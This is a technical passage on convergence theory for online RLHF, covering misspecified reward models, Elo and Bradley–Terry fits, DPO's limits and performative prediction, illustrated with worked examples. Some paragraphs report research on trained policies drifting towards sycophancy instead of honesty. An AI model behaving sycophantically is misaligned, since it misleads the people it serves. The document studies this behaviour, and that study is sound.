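The slope of this gap with respect to v is always 1, so the mean field for v equals the prediction error and is zero only when the prediction is correct. A learner stuck at w = −1 now raises v from 0 to 2, which brings the gap to 1. The extra parameter has removed the trap, and the learner ends at one of a continuous set of perfect fits.

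More generally, if a model can adjust the gap of each comparison independently, its gradient is zero only when every prediction is right. This requires at least as many parameters as distinct comparisons. Large reward models usually have that many for any fixed dataset.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, the independence has to hold throughout training, and a large number of parameters doesn't guarantee that. Mathematicians have proved it for extremely wide networks whose weights hardly move, but such networks behave almost like linear models with fixed features. Online learning also keeps adding new pairs, so the comparisons eventually outnumber the parameters and can't all be independent. Second, the argument is about fitting the labels in the dataset, which may not reflect how often people prefer each answer. If each pair of answers gets only one label, a perfect fit predicts that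 label with certainty and makes the reward gap infinite, even when people split 75 to 25. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect a low training loss, but weaker reason to expect correct reward gaps.

### What the convergence proofs assume

Gaur, Bedi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Global Convergence of Online RLHF with Neural Parametrization*, proved that an online learner with neural networks reaches the best reward, up to approximation errors. One of their assumptions is weak gradient domination:

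constant × (best value − current value) ≤ size of the gradient

Under this condition, the gradient can be zero only at a global optimum. The cubic model violates it because at w = −1 the gradient is zero but the loss is 0.46 above the minimum. The theorem therefore assumes that no such points exist, so it can't be evidence that neural reward models lack them.

The proof also requires that the model can represent the best reward and that the policy's Fisher matrix stays above a positive bound. The Fisher matrix measures how much a small change in the parameters changes the policy's choices, so the bound rules out flat directions, where the parameters change but the choices don't. Many networks have such directions. In a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights has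 no effect on the output. The surplus parameters that help to remove bad minima can therefore also make the Fisher bound fail.

Later work treats the problem as bilevel, with an outer problem that fits the reward and an inner problem that finds the best policy for that reward. Gaur, Singh and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* that bilevel problems are intractable in general when the inner problem is non-convex. They assume the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, under which the squared gradient is at least a constant times the distance from the best value. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) assumes an approximate version of this condition that allows for some error.

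In November 2026, Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal showed in *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* that the PL condition can fail even for smooth policies that give every action a positive probability. They also proved that no bounded, non-constant objective can satisfy it over the whole parameter space. Along a path that starts above the minimum and follows the gradient uphill, the height above the minimum grows at a rate equal to the squared gradient, which under PL is at least proportional to the height. The height therefore grows exponentially, which is impossible for a bounded function. The same reasoning rules out weak gradient domination over the whole space for a bounded objective like the one in the 2024 paper.

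Their own theorem replaces the assumption with a penalty strong enough to keep the policy near its reference, which lets them prove that the inner problem is well behaved. But the theorem then guarantees only that the gradient of the reward objective becomes small, a condition that w = −1 would also satisfy. In a test problem with a one-parameter reward, eight times as much data cut the average squared gradient by a factor of 2.86, close to the predicted 2.83. This supports the predicted rate, but the gradient would also shrink if the learner were approaching a local minimum that isn't the global one.

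*On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves global convergence for policies that amount to training only the last layer of a network. Without an extra penalty, the proof guarantees that the objective has a single peak only while β times the distance from the starting parameters is below about 0.17. At β = 0.25, the odds between two answers can change by at most a factor of 4 within that limit, but the running example with a gap of 1.10 requires a factor of 81. A strong enough extra penalty extends the guarantee to a larger bounded region, but it also pulls the optimum towards the reference model. Linear rewards also remain common in this literature, for example in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026).

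These theorems don't establish whether a reward model avoids bad minima when all its layers are trained. One practical check is to train several copies on the same labels from different starting points. If some copies have a persistently higher loss on fresh comparisons, a bad minimum is a likely cause, though slow learning is another. If the losses match but the copies disagree about new kinds of answer, the cause is probably a flat direction. The check is limited because reward models usually start from the same pre-trained network with only a new output layer, so the copies may all begin in the same basin.

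### When the best policy jumps

The ODE method requires a mean field that changes smoothly with the estimate, but in online learning the policy chooses the comparisons, and the policy can change abruptly. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses how the best policy depends on the reward. For a single choice, changing every score by at most 0.01 changes the best achievable score by at most 0.01, but it can reverse the best policy. If A's score minus B's moves from −0.01 to +0.01, a policy that maximises the score switches from always writing B to always writing A.

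Xu suggests that such jumps explain sudden changes in language models, including turns towards sycophancy. This is plausible but still needs direct evidence, because the theorem concerns exactly optimal policies, while training usually moves a policy gradually.

A jump in the policy can itself create a wrong stable equilibrium. Suppose a model scores formal answers w higher than plain ones, and the policy always writes two answers in the higher-scoring style for people to compare. The model computes the gap between the two plain answers as w, and between the two formal answers as w² − w/2. The true value of w is 2, which fits both kinds of comparison exactly. Just below w = 0, people compare plain answers and the mean field is +0.38. Just above 0, they compare formal answers and it is −0.23. The updates on both sides push the estimate back to 0, so it stays there. At 0 the model predicts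 a 50% preference in each pair, but people actually prefer one answer 88% of the time in the plain pair and 95% of the time in the formal pair.

No ordinary differential equation describes this resting point, because the mean field isn't zero on either side of it. A differential inclusion does. It replaces the single rate of change with a set of permitted rates:

rate of change of w ∈ F(w)

The symbol ∈ means "is a member of". Away from the jump, F(w) contains only the mean field. At w = 0 it contains every value from −0.23 to +0.38, including zero, so staying at w = 0 is a solution. The estimate stays there by moving back and forth across 0, with plain answers in about 37% of the comparisons, so that the pushes in the two directions cancel.

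*Stochastic Approximations and Differential Inclusions* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin, 2005) extended the ODE method to this setting. Each set F(w) must be closed, bounded and convex, the graph of F must be closed, and the size of F(w) must grow at most linearly with the size of w. If the estimates also stay bounded, the steps shrink suitably and the noise averages out, then the algorithm's long-run behaviour is again of a kind that is possible under the inclusion.

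An inclusion can have several solutions that start from the same point. With the interface that highlights the higher-rated answer, the updates jump at a gap of 0. If the highlight is strong enough, they point away from 0 on both sides, so an estimate that starts at exactly 0 can stay there, rise or fall.

Xu also proves that rewarding randomness in the policy removes the jumps but gives up some reward. A KL penalty has a similar effect. In the example with two styles, if the reference model writes both equally often, the share of formal comparisons becomes σ(w/β). With β = 0.25, the policy near w = 0 produces enough plain comparisons for the learner to get past the trap and reach w = 2. With β = 0.05, the policy is also continuous, but it changes so steeply that a wrong stable equilibrium remains at about w = 0.03.

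## What is learned when the reward model cannot represent the preferences?

A perfect fit existed for the neural learner that stopped at w = −1, but the learner did not reach it. Often no perfect fit exists because the reward model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters can reproduce the pattern in people's choices. If the labels are honest, the loss has a single minimum and the steps are suitable, the learner settles on the parameters that best fit the comparisons it sees. A different mix of comparisons from the same people can have a different best fit.

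### The equilibrium condition

Give every answer its own score, write rᵢ for the score of answer i, and update the scores by the Elo rule. Let qᵢⱼ be the share of comparisons that pair i with j, and Pᵢⱼ the probability that people prefer i. The mean field for rᵢ is then the sum, over all the other answers j, of

qᵢⱼ × [Pᵢⱼ − σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)]

At an equilibrium this sum is zero for every answer, so

sum of qᵢⱼ × Pᵢⱼ = sum of qᵢⱼ × σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

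The left side is how often answer i wins, and the right side is how often the model predicts it will win. These totals must match for each answer, but the model can still be wrong about individual pairs, because an overestimate against one opponent can cancel an underestimate against another.

If the Bradley–Terry model is right, the true scores make every bracket zero, so the q's don't matter. If the model is misspecified, some brackets stay above or below zero, and the q's determine how they balance.

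### Three answers and no scores that fit

Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 90% of the time. In log-odds, these gaps are 0.41, 0.41 and 2.20. Scores that put A 0.41 above B and B 2.20 above C would put A 2.60 above C, but the real gap is 0.41, so no three scores can reproduce all three preference rates.

If people compare each pair 100 times, A beats B about 60 times and C about 60 times, and B beats C about 90 times. A therefore wins about 120 comparisons, B wins 130 and C wins 50. With C's score set to 0, the model matches these totals by scoring A at 1.03 and B at 1.17. It predicts that A beats B 46 times and C 74 times, which adds up to the right total for A but is wrong for both pairs. It ranks B first, although most people prefer A to B and most prefer A to C.

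The ranking changes if people rarely compare B with C:

| B–C comparisons, relative to each other pair | A's score | B's score | Predicted A over B | Predicted A over C | Predicted B over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 1.50 | 1.98 | 38% | 82% | 88% |
| Equally many | 1.03 | 1.17 | 46% | 74% | 76% |
| Half as many | 0.85 | 0.85 | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| A tenth as many | 0.55 | 0.28 | 57% | 63% | 57% |
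| People's real choices | | | 60% | 60% | 90% |

A ranks first whenever B–C comparisons make up less than 20% of the total. With β = 0.25 and a reference model that writes all three answers equally often, the policy writes B 64% of the time and A 36% when the pairs are sampled equally often. With a tenth as many B–C comparisons, it writes A 69% of the time and B 23%.

The loss is still convex in the scores, so each fit in the table is a stable equilibrium and the only one for its mix of comparisons. Restarting the learner from another point would reveal a trap like the one at w = −1, but here it leads to the same scores. The equilibrium moves only if the mix of comparisons changes.

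### What the Elo research found

*Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) defines a player's final rating as the one at which the expected change is zero. For any number of players, the paper proves that final ratings exist and are unique, up to an added constant, exactly when the pairings connect all the players, directly or through others. It also proves that if no set of ratings reproduces the true winning chances, at least two schedules of matches lead to different final ratings.

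The proof of the second result uses schedules with no loops, so only one chain of matches links any two players. Elo can then fit every scheduled pair exactly, and the rating difference between two players who never meet is the sum of the log-odds along the chain. If people in the three-answer example compare only A with B and B with C, the fitted gap between A and C is 2.60, which predicts that 93% prefer A to C, but 60% actually do. If they compare only A with C and B with C, the fit puts B 1.79 above A and predicts that 14% prefer A to B.

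(Hamilton and colleagues left open whether ratings with a constant step size have a long-run distribution at all when the model is wrong. According to Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, David Aldous had already proved in 2017 that they have exactly one.)

Tang and colleagues tested whether the Bradley–Terry model fits real data from chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble, StarCraft, Renju, Hearthstone and Chatbot Arena, where people have cast 1.5 million votes comparing language models' answers. For most datasets, they fitted ratings to half of the games and then checked whether those ratings improved a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the other half. If the model were correct, the ratings would not improve it. They rejected the model on all eight datasets, and the evidence against it was weakest on Chatbot Arena (p = 0.001).

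Yet Elo predicted the next result well. Tang and colleagues compared it with Elo2k, which gives each player several numbers and can represent cycles, and with a table of each pair's past results. The figures below are average losses, where lower is better and always predicting 50% gives 0.693.

| Dataset | Games per player | Elo | Elo2k | Table of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
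| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |

Elo beat Elo2k on five of the eight datasets, and beat the table of pairs on five of the six where both were run. A learner's total loss is the loss of the best fixed setting in hindsight, which measures the misfit, plus the regret from learning that setting. Elo's average regret per game is at most proportional to √(N/T) for N players and T games, even if the model is wrong or skills change. A richer model eventually fits better but has more to learn, and with a few dozen games per player, the extra regret outweighs the better fit.

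This guarantee covers predictions for the matches that take place, but ranking requires a further assumption. Tang and colleagues prove that Elo ranks players by average win rate if the two players in each match are drawn independently. The condition then makes player i's average win rate equal to the average of σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) over a common pool of opponents, which increases with rᵢ. B therefore ranks first under equal sampling, since it wins 65% of its comparisons and A wins 60%.

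Players in real matches are rarely paired independently. Strong players tend to play each other, and in Chatbot Arena the ratings of the two models in a comparison correlated at 0.37. Tang and colleagues constructed five players, numbered from best to worst, where each player does at least as well as every weaker one against any opponent. Player 2 would beat player 3 in 60% of games, but the two never play each other. Player 3 plays only the weakest player and wins 99% of those games. The fit gives player 3 a score of 4.60 and player 2 a score of 0.89, so it predicts that player 3 would win 98% of games between them. After 10,000 simulated games, the confidence interval ran from 4.18 to 4.68 for player 3 and from 0.72 to 1.17 for player 2. These intervals measure sampling noise in the best fit, so they can be narrow even when the best fit ranks the players in the wrong order.

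### Raters who disagree

Preferences like those in the three-answer example can arise even when every rater has a consistent ranking. Suppose A is a divisive answer that 60% of raters like best and 40% like least, and B is a compromise that nine in ten of each group prefer to C. The pooled choices then match the example exactly, with A preferred to B 60% of the time, A to C 60%, and B to C 90%.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat the rater's identity as hidden context, which affects the choice but isn't an input to the reward model. They prove that if people compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats another. Borda count is also a voting rule, so a developer who pools raters is combining their preferences by that rule, probably unintentionally.

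Under this rule, adding an irrelevant answer can change the winner. With only A and B on offer, A ranks first by 0.41, but adding C, which loses to both, puts B ahead. Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose some raters who like A best start voting for C over B, even though they prefer B. If they make up slightly more than 10% of all raters, B's average falls below A's and A wins.

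Choices also don't show how much an answer matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an assistant for college applicants that asks users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, using invented values, that the information is worth 10 units to the 20% of users who qualify and −1 unit to everyone else, because it annoys them. On average it is worth 1.2 units per user, but it wins only 20% of the comparisons, so its learned gap is −1.39. With just two options, the Bradley–Terry model reproduces the votes perfectly here, so the error wouldn't appear as a misfit.

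Their remedy, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. The team tested it on data in which some raters had judged how helpful an answer was and others whether it avoided assisting with harmful requests. The method detected the conflict without data on which instructions each rater had. Penalising answers with a wide range of scores made the model much less likely to prefer answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. This is good evidence that a developer can detect where pooled raters disagree, though it doesn't settle whose preference should prevail.

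### DPO as a restricted reward model

DPO computes its scores from the policy's probabilities, so it can only learn scores that correspond to a policy the network can express. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and answers, so DPO cannot represent most reward functions. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO finds the best fit among the reward functions it can represent, weighting each pair by how often it occurs in the data. This holds even with unlimited, honest labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

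Their example has three answers, X, Y and Z, with true scores of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and writes the answers with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so making X more likely makes Y less likely, whatever people think of Y. The policy starts at θ = 0, where each answer is equally likely.

With β = 1, the implied scores are θ, −θ and 0. If nearly all the comparisons are between X and Z, DPO matches the true gap of 1 between them by moving θ close to 1. The policy then produces X 67% of the time, Z 24%, and Y, the best answer, only 9%. Its average true score falls to 1.85, from 2 for the model it started from. With equal numbers of each comparison, θ would settle near −0.43, and Y would become the most likely answer.

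A separate reward model avoids this. It can store the scores 2, 3 and 1 even though the policy can't express them, and the second stage of RLHF then optimizes for the best policy available. In this example, that policy has θ close to −1 and writes Y about two-thirds of the time.

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds extra variables to DPO's scores along directions that don't affect which way the policy should move. Here, a variable can raise X and Y together by 1.5. Then θ = −0.5 reproduces all three true gaps, so the mix of comparisons no longer matters. AuxDPO closely matches two-stage RLHF only when β is large and the policy moves little. At β = 1, two-stage RLHF moves about twice as far. On language models, AuxDPO consistently agreed with held-out human preferences more often than DPO did.

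### When the best fit chooses its own data

So far the mix of comparisons has been fixed. In many problems the learner's beliefs determine its actions, and its actions determine what it observes. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define an equilibrium for this case by two requirements:

- The action is optimal under the belief.
- The belief is the best fit, among those the learner considers possible, to the data that the action produces.

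"Best fit" again means the smallest KL divergence from the truth, weighted by how often the learner takes each action. The "Berk" in the name is Robert Berk, who showed in 1966 that a Bayesian with a wrong model ends up believing whichever of the model's hypotheses is closest to the truth in KL divergence.

One of their examples is a monopolist who can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price earns 68 and the high price earns 20. The monopolist believes that sales equal a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The true values are a = 42 and b = 4, both outside those ranges.

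If the monopolist always charges 2, the best fit is a = 40 and b = 3. This fit predicts sales at the low price perfectly, but it also predicts sales of 10 at the high price, which would earn 100, so the monopolist switches. If the monopolist always charges 10, the best fits correctly predict earnings of 20 at that price, but they predict earnings of 54 to 60 at the low price, so the monopolist switches back. In the only equilibrium, the monopolist mixes the two prices, charging 2 in 35 periods out of 36. The belief that best fits the resulting sales is a = 40 and b = 3.33, under which both prices seem to earn 66.7.

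Esponda and Pouzo prove that every finite problem of this kind has at least one Berk–Nash equilibrium, and that behaviour can settle only at such an equilibrium. When the learner's model is correct and the data identify a single belief, the definition reduces to ordinary Nash equilibrium. Online RLHF has the same circular structure.

*Epistemic Traps* (2026) applies the idea to sycophancy. Its agent chooses between an honest action, which has objective success probability p_H, and a sycophantic one, which has p_S. An agent with a correct model is honest whenever p_H is larger than p_S. In the paper's misspecified model, the agent is guaranteed to be honest only if p_H is above one half and p_S is below it. If p_H is 0.9 and p_S is 0.6, for example, honesty succeeds more often, but the theorem does not rule out sycophancy. The result is about a stylised agent with two actions. Whether language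 models are misspecified in this way is an empirical question.

### Does behaviour settle?

Esponda and Pouzo's theorem describes where behaviour can settle, but not whether it will. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) use stochastic approximation to answer whether it will in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*. They track the share of past periods in which the agent took each action. After t periods, a new action moves these shares by 1/(t + 1) times the difference between the action and the current shares, so the steps shrink as t grows.

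The agent's beliefs seem to complicate this, since they depend on the whole history. But the team prove that beliefs eventually concentrate on the models that nearly best fit the data for the current shares. The shares therefore determine the beliefs, the beliefs determine the next action, and the long-run path follows

rate of change of the shares ∈ (optimal actions under the best-fit beliefs) − (current shares)

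This is a differential inclusion because an agent who is indifferent between two actions may take either. The policy that jumped between formal and plain answers also followed a differential inclusion.

In their simplest example, action 1 produces a "high" outcome three times in four and action 2 produces it one time in four. The agent wrongly believes that the action makes no difference. It prefers action 1 when it expects a low outcome and action 2 when it expects a high one. If s is the share of the time the agent has taken action 1, the best-fitting probability of a high outcome is 1/4 + s/2. When s is below one half, that probability is also below one half, so the agent takes action 1 and s rises. When s is above one half, the agent takes action 2 and s falls. The agent never stops switching between the actions, but the share of each converges to one half.

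With more equilibria, the starting beliefs can matter. In another example the agent's estimate lies between 0 and 1 and has three equilibria, at 0, 1/3 and 2/3. Those at 0 and 2/3 attract nearby estimates and the one at 1/3 repels them. The team prove that an agent never converges to a repelling equilibrium, and that under a slightly stronger condition than attraction, some starting beliefs give a positive chance of convergence. (Benaïm's theorem on attainable points doesn't apply, because one of its technical assumptions fails here, so they needed a new proof.)

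The estimate converges with probability 1 if the unknown is a single number, the best fit is always unique, and there are finitely many equilibrium values. With more unknowns, it may not converge. In the team's example with three actions, even the shares never settle and instead follow a limit cycle.

These theorems assume a Bayesian agent that weighs all its data equally. A reward model trained by gradient steps differs in detail, and a policy with a KL penalty changes smoothly instead of switching abruptly. The general method still applies, but each new learner needs its own mean field.

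### When is a best fit good enough?

Every reward model is misspecified to some degree, but with three answers there is an exact test of whether the misfit changes anything important. At equilibrium, the errors must have the same sign around the loop from A to B to C and back to A. The fitted gap between A and B therefore always lies between the direct log-odds, 0.41, and the log-odds by way of C, which are 0.41 − 2.20 = −1.79. The mix of comparisons can reverse the order of A and B exactly when these two values have opposite signs, as they do here.

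Many misfits pass this test easily. Hamilton and colleagues consider three players who choose only between rock and scissors, playing rock 75%, 50% and 25% of the time, with draws decided by a coin flip. The first player beats the second 62.5% of the time, the second beats the third equally often, and the first beats the third 75% of the time. Given the first two win rates, the Bradley–Terry model would predict 73.5% for the last one, an error of 1.5 percentage points that hardly anyone would care about. The Chatbot Arena results suggest a similarly small misfit on average, because even with 23,000 comparisons per model the richer methods predicted no better than Elo. With 1.5 million votes, a statistical test can reject a model whose errors are too small to matter.

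A large misfit can also be harmless if it leaves the best policy unchanged. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) study how people compare short segments of behaviour. The usual model assumes that people add up the reward within each segment. They argue that people instead judge how far each segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. For example, two segments may each lose 2 points for time taken, but people will prefer the one that heads towards the goal.

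A learner with the usual model then learns the advantage of each action instead of its reward. If it learns the advantage exactly, maximising it as though it were reward gives the same optimal policies, because the best action in every situation scores 0 and all others score less. If the estimates contain errors, some best actions may score above 0, and a policy could increase its total score by repeating a loop of those actions. In 90 small simulated worlds, maximising the estimated advantage as reward no longer differed from taking the action with the highest estimated advantage once the scores were shifted so that the best action in each situation scored exactly 0.

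Tasks that can end early are more dangerous because adding a constant to every step's score can make ending the task look attractive or terrible, even though it doesn't change the predicted choices between segments of equal length. Knox and colleagues found that the wrong model works decently in such tasks only if the developer changes how the segments are collected.

Average prediction error is a poor guide to whether the best-fitting reward model is good enough. In the five-player example, Elo can predict every scheduled match almost perfectly and still misrank two players who never meet. A more direct check is to refit the model with different weights on different kinds of comparison. If the preferred answers stay the same, the misfit probably doesn't matter for them. If they change, the developer needs direct comparisons between the leading candidates, or a model that can represent the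 disagreement.

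## What happens when the policy generates the comparisons it is trained on?

When a reward model can't fit everyone's choices, its best fit depends on which answers people compare. In online RLHF, a policy trained with the previous reward model generates those answers, so each reward model influences the data for the next one. This loop can settle on a reward model that fits its own data perfectly but still leads to a bad policy.

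### Performative prediction

Many predictions change the thing they predict. If a navigation app forecasts a quick trip, more drivers take that road and the trip slows down. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, use this example to illustrate performative prediction, a framework that Perdomo and three colleagues introduced the same year. It has two notions of a good model:

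- A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on the data that its own use produces.
- A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower average loss on the data that the other model's use would produce.

A small example shows how the stable point can differ from the optimum. Suppose a developer chooses a number x and incurs a loss of x² + z, where z is an outcome that depends on the choice and averages μx. Retraining treats the current distribution of z as fixed, so changing x affects only the x² term. Retraining therefore moves to x = 0 in one step and stays there. But the average loss from actually using x is x² + μx, which is lowest at x = −μ/2. With μ = 2, the average loss is 0 at the stable point and −1 at the optimum. The stable point can even be the worst choice available. If z averages −2|x| instead and x must lie between −1 and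 1, retraining still settles at 0, but every other choice has a lower average loss.

(Berk–Nash equilibrium applies the same idea of a best fit to self-produced data to an agent that chooses actions.)

The word "stable" is misleading here, because a performatively stable model can be an equilibrium that repels nearby estimates. The anchored learner, whose labels leaned towards its own estimate, has equilibria at −1.66, −0.21 and 2.15. All three are performatively stable, although the one at −0.21 is an unstable equilibrium.

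A performatively optimal estimate can also be wrong. For the anchored learner, this estimate is about 2.35, which is even further from the true gap of 0.2 than 2.15 is. The loss measures how well the learner predicts labels, and labels are easier to predict when the system has pushed nearly everyone towards the same answer. The average loss is 0.33 at 2.35 and 0.67 at the true gap.

### When repeated retraining converges

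Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single performatively stable model if the data respond weakly enough. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, restate the condition, which involves three numbers:

- ε, the sensitivity: moving the model by one unit moves the data by at most ε. (The measure is the earth mover's distance, the average distance that data points would have to travel to turn one distribution into the other.)
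- s, the smoothness: moving the model or a data point by one unit changes the gradient of the loss by at most s.
- c, the curvature: the loss curves upwards by at least c in every direction, for every data point.

Retraining converges if ε × s / c is less than 1. If two models are one unit apart, the data they generate differ by at most ε, so the gradients of their losses differ by at most ε × s. Because the loss curves upwards by at least c, the models that best fit the two datasets are at most ε × s / c apart. When this ratio is less than 1, retraining brings any two models closer together, and repeating it brings them all to the same point.

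For example, suppose the model is a single number θ that predicts an outcome with squared loss, and the outcome averages 1 + εθ. Here s and c are equal, so whether retraining converges depends only on ε. With ε = 0.5, retraining from θ = 0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, converging to 2. With ε = 1.5, it gives 1, 2.5, 4.75 and grows without bound.

The stability test for the anchored learner applied this condition only to the response near an equilibrium. The theorem requires the response to be weak everywhere, which would rule out three equilibria.

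Mendler-Dünner and colleagues extended the result to learners that see one data point at a time, using two versions of stochastic gradient descent. "Greedy deploy" releases the updated model after every data point, and "lazy deploy" makes many updates between releases. These correspond roughly to the online and periodic schemes that Asghari and colleagues compared for language models. Under greedy deployment, the expected squared distance from the stable model falls as 1/k after k releases. Lazy deployment can reach the same accuracy with far fewer releases if it collects enough data between them. In their simulations, greedy deployment generally did better when the data responded weakly to the released model, and lazy deployment when they responded strongly.

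They also showed that once ε reaches the threshold c/s, gradient descent never converges to a stable point on some problems, whatever its step sizes. If the loss is convex but has no minimum curvature, gradient descent can fail to converge however weakly the data respond.

Even below the threshold, feedback from the model to the data slows learning. In *Stochastic Approximation with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, Cutler, Díaz and Drusvyatskiy (2022) prove that with step sizes proportional to 1/t^k, for k between 1/2 and 1, the estimates converge to the equilibrium with probability 1 and the error of their running average is approximately normal. In the example with squared loss, the standard deviation of that error is proportional to 1/((1 − ε)√t). A learner with ε = 0.5 therefore needs four times as much data as one whose data don't respond to the model, and a learner with ε = 0.9 needs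 100 times as much. Cutler and colleagues also show that, in a worst-case sense, no other method for finding the equilibrium does better in the long run.

### Stability without a stable model

If a small change in the model can change the data abruptly, there may be no performatively stable model. Suppose a model's estimate θ lies between 0 and 1, and the outcome it estimates is 1 when θ is at most 1/2 and 0 when θ is larger. Retraining on only the latest data makes θ alternate between 0 and 1 forever, while fitting all the data collected so far makes it approach 1/2.

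Farina and Perdomo generalise this to any learner with no regret, meaning that its average regret per round, measured against the best single model in hindsight, shrinks to zero. Many standard methods have this property, including gradient descent on convex losses. Their theorem applies to a mixture that uses one of the learner's T past models, chosen at random. On average over the data this mixture produces, no single model would do better than the mixture by more than the learner's total regret divided by T.

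The theorem assumes nothing about how people respond to the model. The proof works because regret bounds hold for any sequence of data, even when the data depend on the learner's latest model. These bounds apply to the loss on the observed data points. Each point is a fresh draw from the distribution the current model produces, so the differences between observed and expected losses average out.

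For gradient descent with step sizes proportional to 1/√t, the shortfall from stability after T steps falls as 1/√T. This result covers linear reward models trained on comparisons. The retraining theorem doesn't cover them because the loss on a single comparison curves in only one direction.

Farina and Perdomo argue that this result explains why common learning methods don't produce runaway feedback loops. That seems right if "runaway" means that the developer keeps finding a better fit to past data. But an anchored learner that stays at −1.66 also has no regret, because its predictions match its labels, even though it ranks the two answers in the wrong order. A learner that cycles forever can also satisfy the definition. The guarantee is for a model chosen at random from all the past ones, whereas developers usually release the latest.

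The result also weakens when an action affects what happens next, as in a conversation with several turns. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) studies policies that change both the rewards and how one situation leads to another. Mixtures can always reach local stability, which roughly means that no small change to the policy would help. But Mandal constructs a case in which every mixture falls short of global stability by a fixed amount. A very different policy would reach situations that the deployed ones rarely visit, so it can be much better even when no small change would help.

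### Does RLHF meet the condition?

We can apply the framework to RLHF by treating the reward model as the deployed model. Its data are then people's comparisons of answers from a policy trained on its scores. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) makes this connection and concludes that the convergence condition generally fails. A small change in the reward model can cause a large change in the best policy, so the data can be extremely sensitive to the reward model.

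A KL penalty limits the sensitivity, but a weak one doesn't limit it by much. In the two-answer example, the probability that the best policy writes A changes by at most 1/(4β) per unit of the gap. This limit is 1 for β = 0.25 and 2,500 for β = 0.0001, the value Wolf and colleagues used in their experiments.

Failing the condition only removes a guarantee. If people label honestly, the data has full coverage, and the reward model can represent people's preferences, the learner still converges to the true reward, however strongly the policy reacts. Sensitivity becomes dangerous when something else is also wrong, such as a reward model too simple to represent those preferences.

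### A fast reward model and a slow policy

Online RLHF updates two sets of parameters, φ for the reward model and θ for the policy. The ODE method handles both at once, but the analysis is much easier if one set changes much faster than the other.

Suppose the reward model's steps are 1/t^0.6 and the policy's are 1/t. The policy's step is then about 16% of the reward model's after 100 updates, and 2.5% after 10,000. By the time the policy has changed noticeably, the reward model has had many updates in which to fit the current policy's answers. In the limit, we can treat the reward model as fully fitted at every moment. Write φ*(θ) for the reward model that best fits comparisons among the answers of policy θ. The two equations then reduce to one:

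rate of change of θ = average policy update at θ, using the reward model φ*(θ)

A developer can get close to this without choosing such step sizes, by training the reward model nearly to convergence between small policy updates. Many pipelines do the opposite and train the policy for thousands of steps against each reward model. The relative speeds don't affect where the equilibria are, because both average updates are zero at an equilibrium and rescaling them doesn't change that. But they can affect which equilibria are stable and which one the system reaches.

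### The term that standard training leaves out

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, start from this picture. They ask what the policy update would be if it accounted for retraining. The policy's objective is the average score of its answers minus the KL penalty, with scores from φ*(θ). A change in θ affects this objective in two ways, and by the chain rule the total gradient is

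(effect of θ with the reward model held fixed) + (effect of φ on the scores) × (effect of θ on φ*)

Standard algorithms compute only the part before the plus sign. The rest, which Gauthier and colleagues call the parameter-steering gradient, measures how the policy's answers change the next reward model and, through it, the scores. The example with loss x² + z has the same structure. The full derivative of the average loss is 2x + μ, but retraining uses only 2x, so it stops at x = 0.

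The missing part is equivalent to adjusting the reward of each answer. If the reward model overrates an answer, people's feedback on that answer will lower its score at the next retraining. Taking this into account would reduce the answer's reward now. If the reward model underrates an answer, the adjustment generally increases its reward. Standard training leaves out these corrections and keeps moving the policy towards whatever the current reward model overrates. Gauthier and colleagues call this failure "alignment collapse".

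This argument assumes that the system doesn't influence people's feedback. If the system's view biases their labels towards it, as in the anchored example, a policy that accounted for its influence could benefit from increasing that bias.

### An exact case

Gauthier and colleagues prove that standard training reaches a bad equilibrium in one simplified model, which we can work through with numbers. Describe each answer by two features, y = (y₁, y₂). People give it a rating, which peaks at 10 for the answer (2, 1) and falls with distance from it:

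rating = 10 × e^(−0.3 × squared distance from (2, 1))

The reward model's score is a weighted sum of the features, w·y, so it can't represent a peak. The policy always gives the answer that maximises the score minus 0.1 times the squared length of y, a cost that stands in for the KL penalty. That answer is y = 5w. After each rating, the reward model updates its weights:

new w = old w + step size × (rating − score) × y

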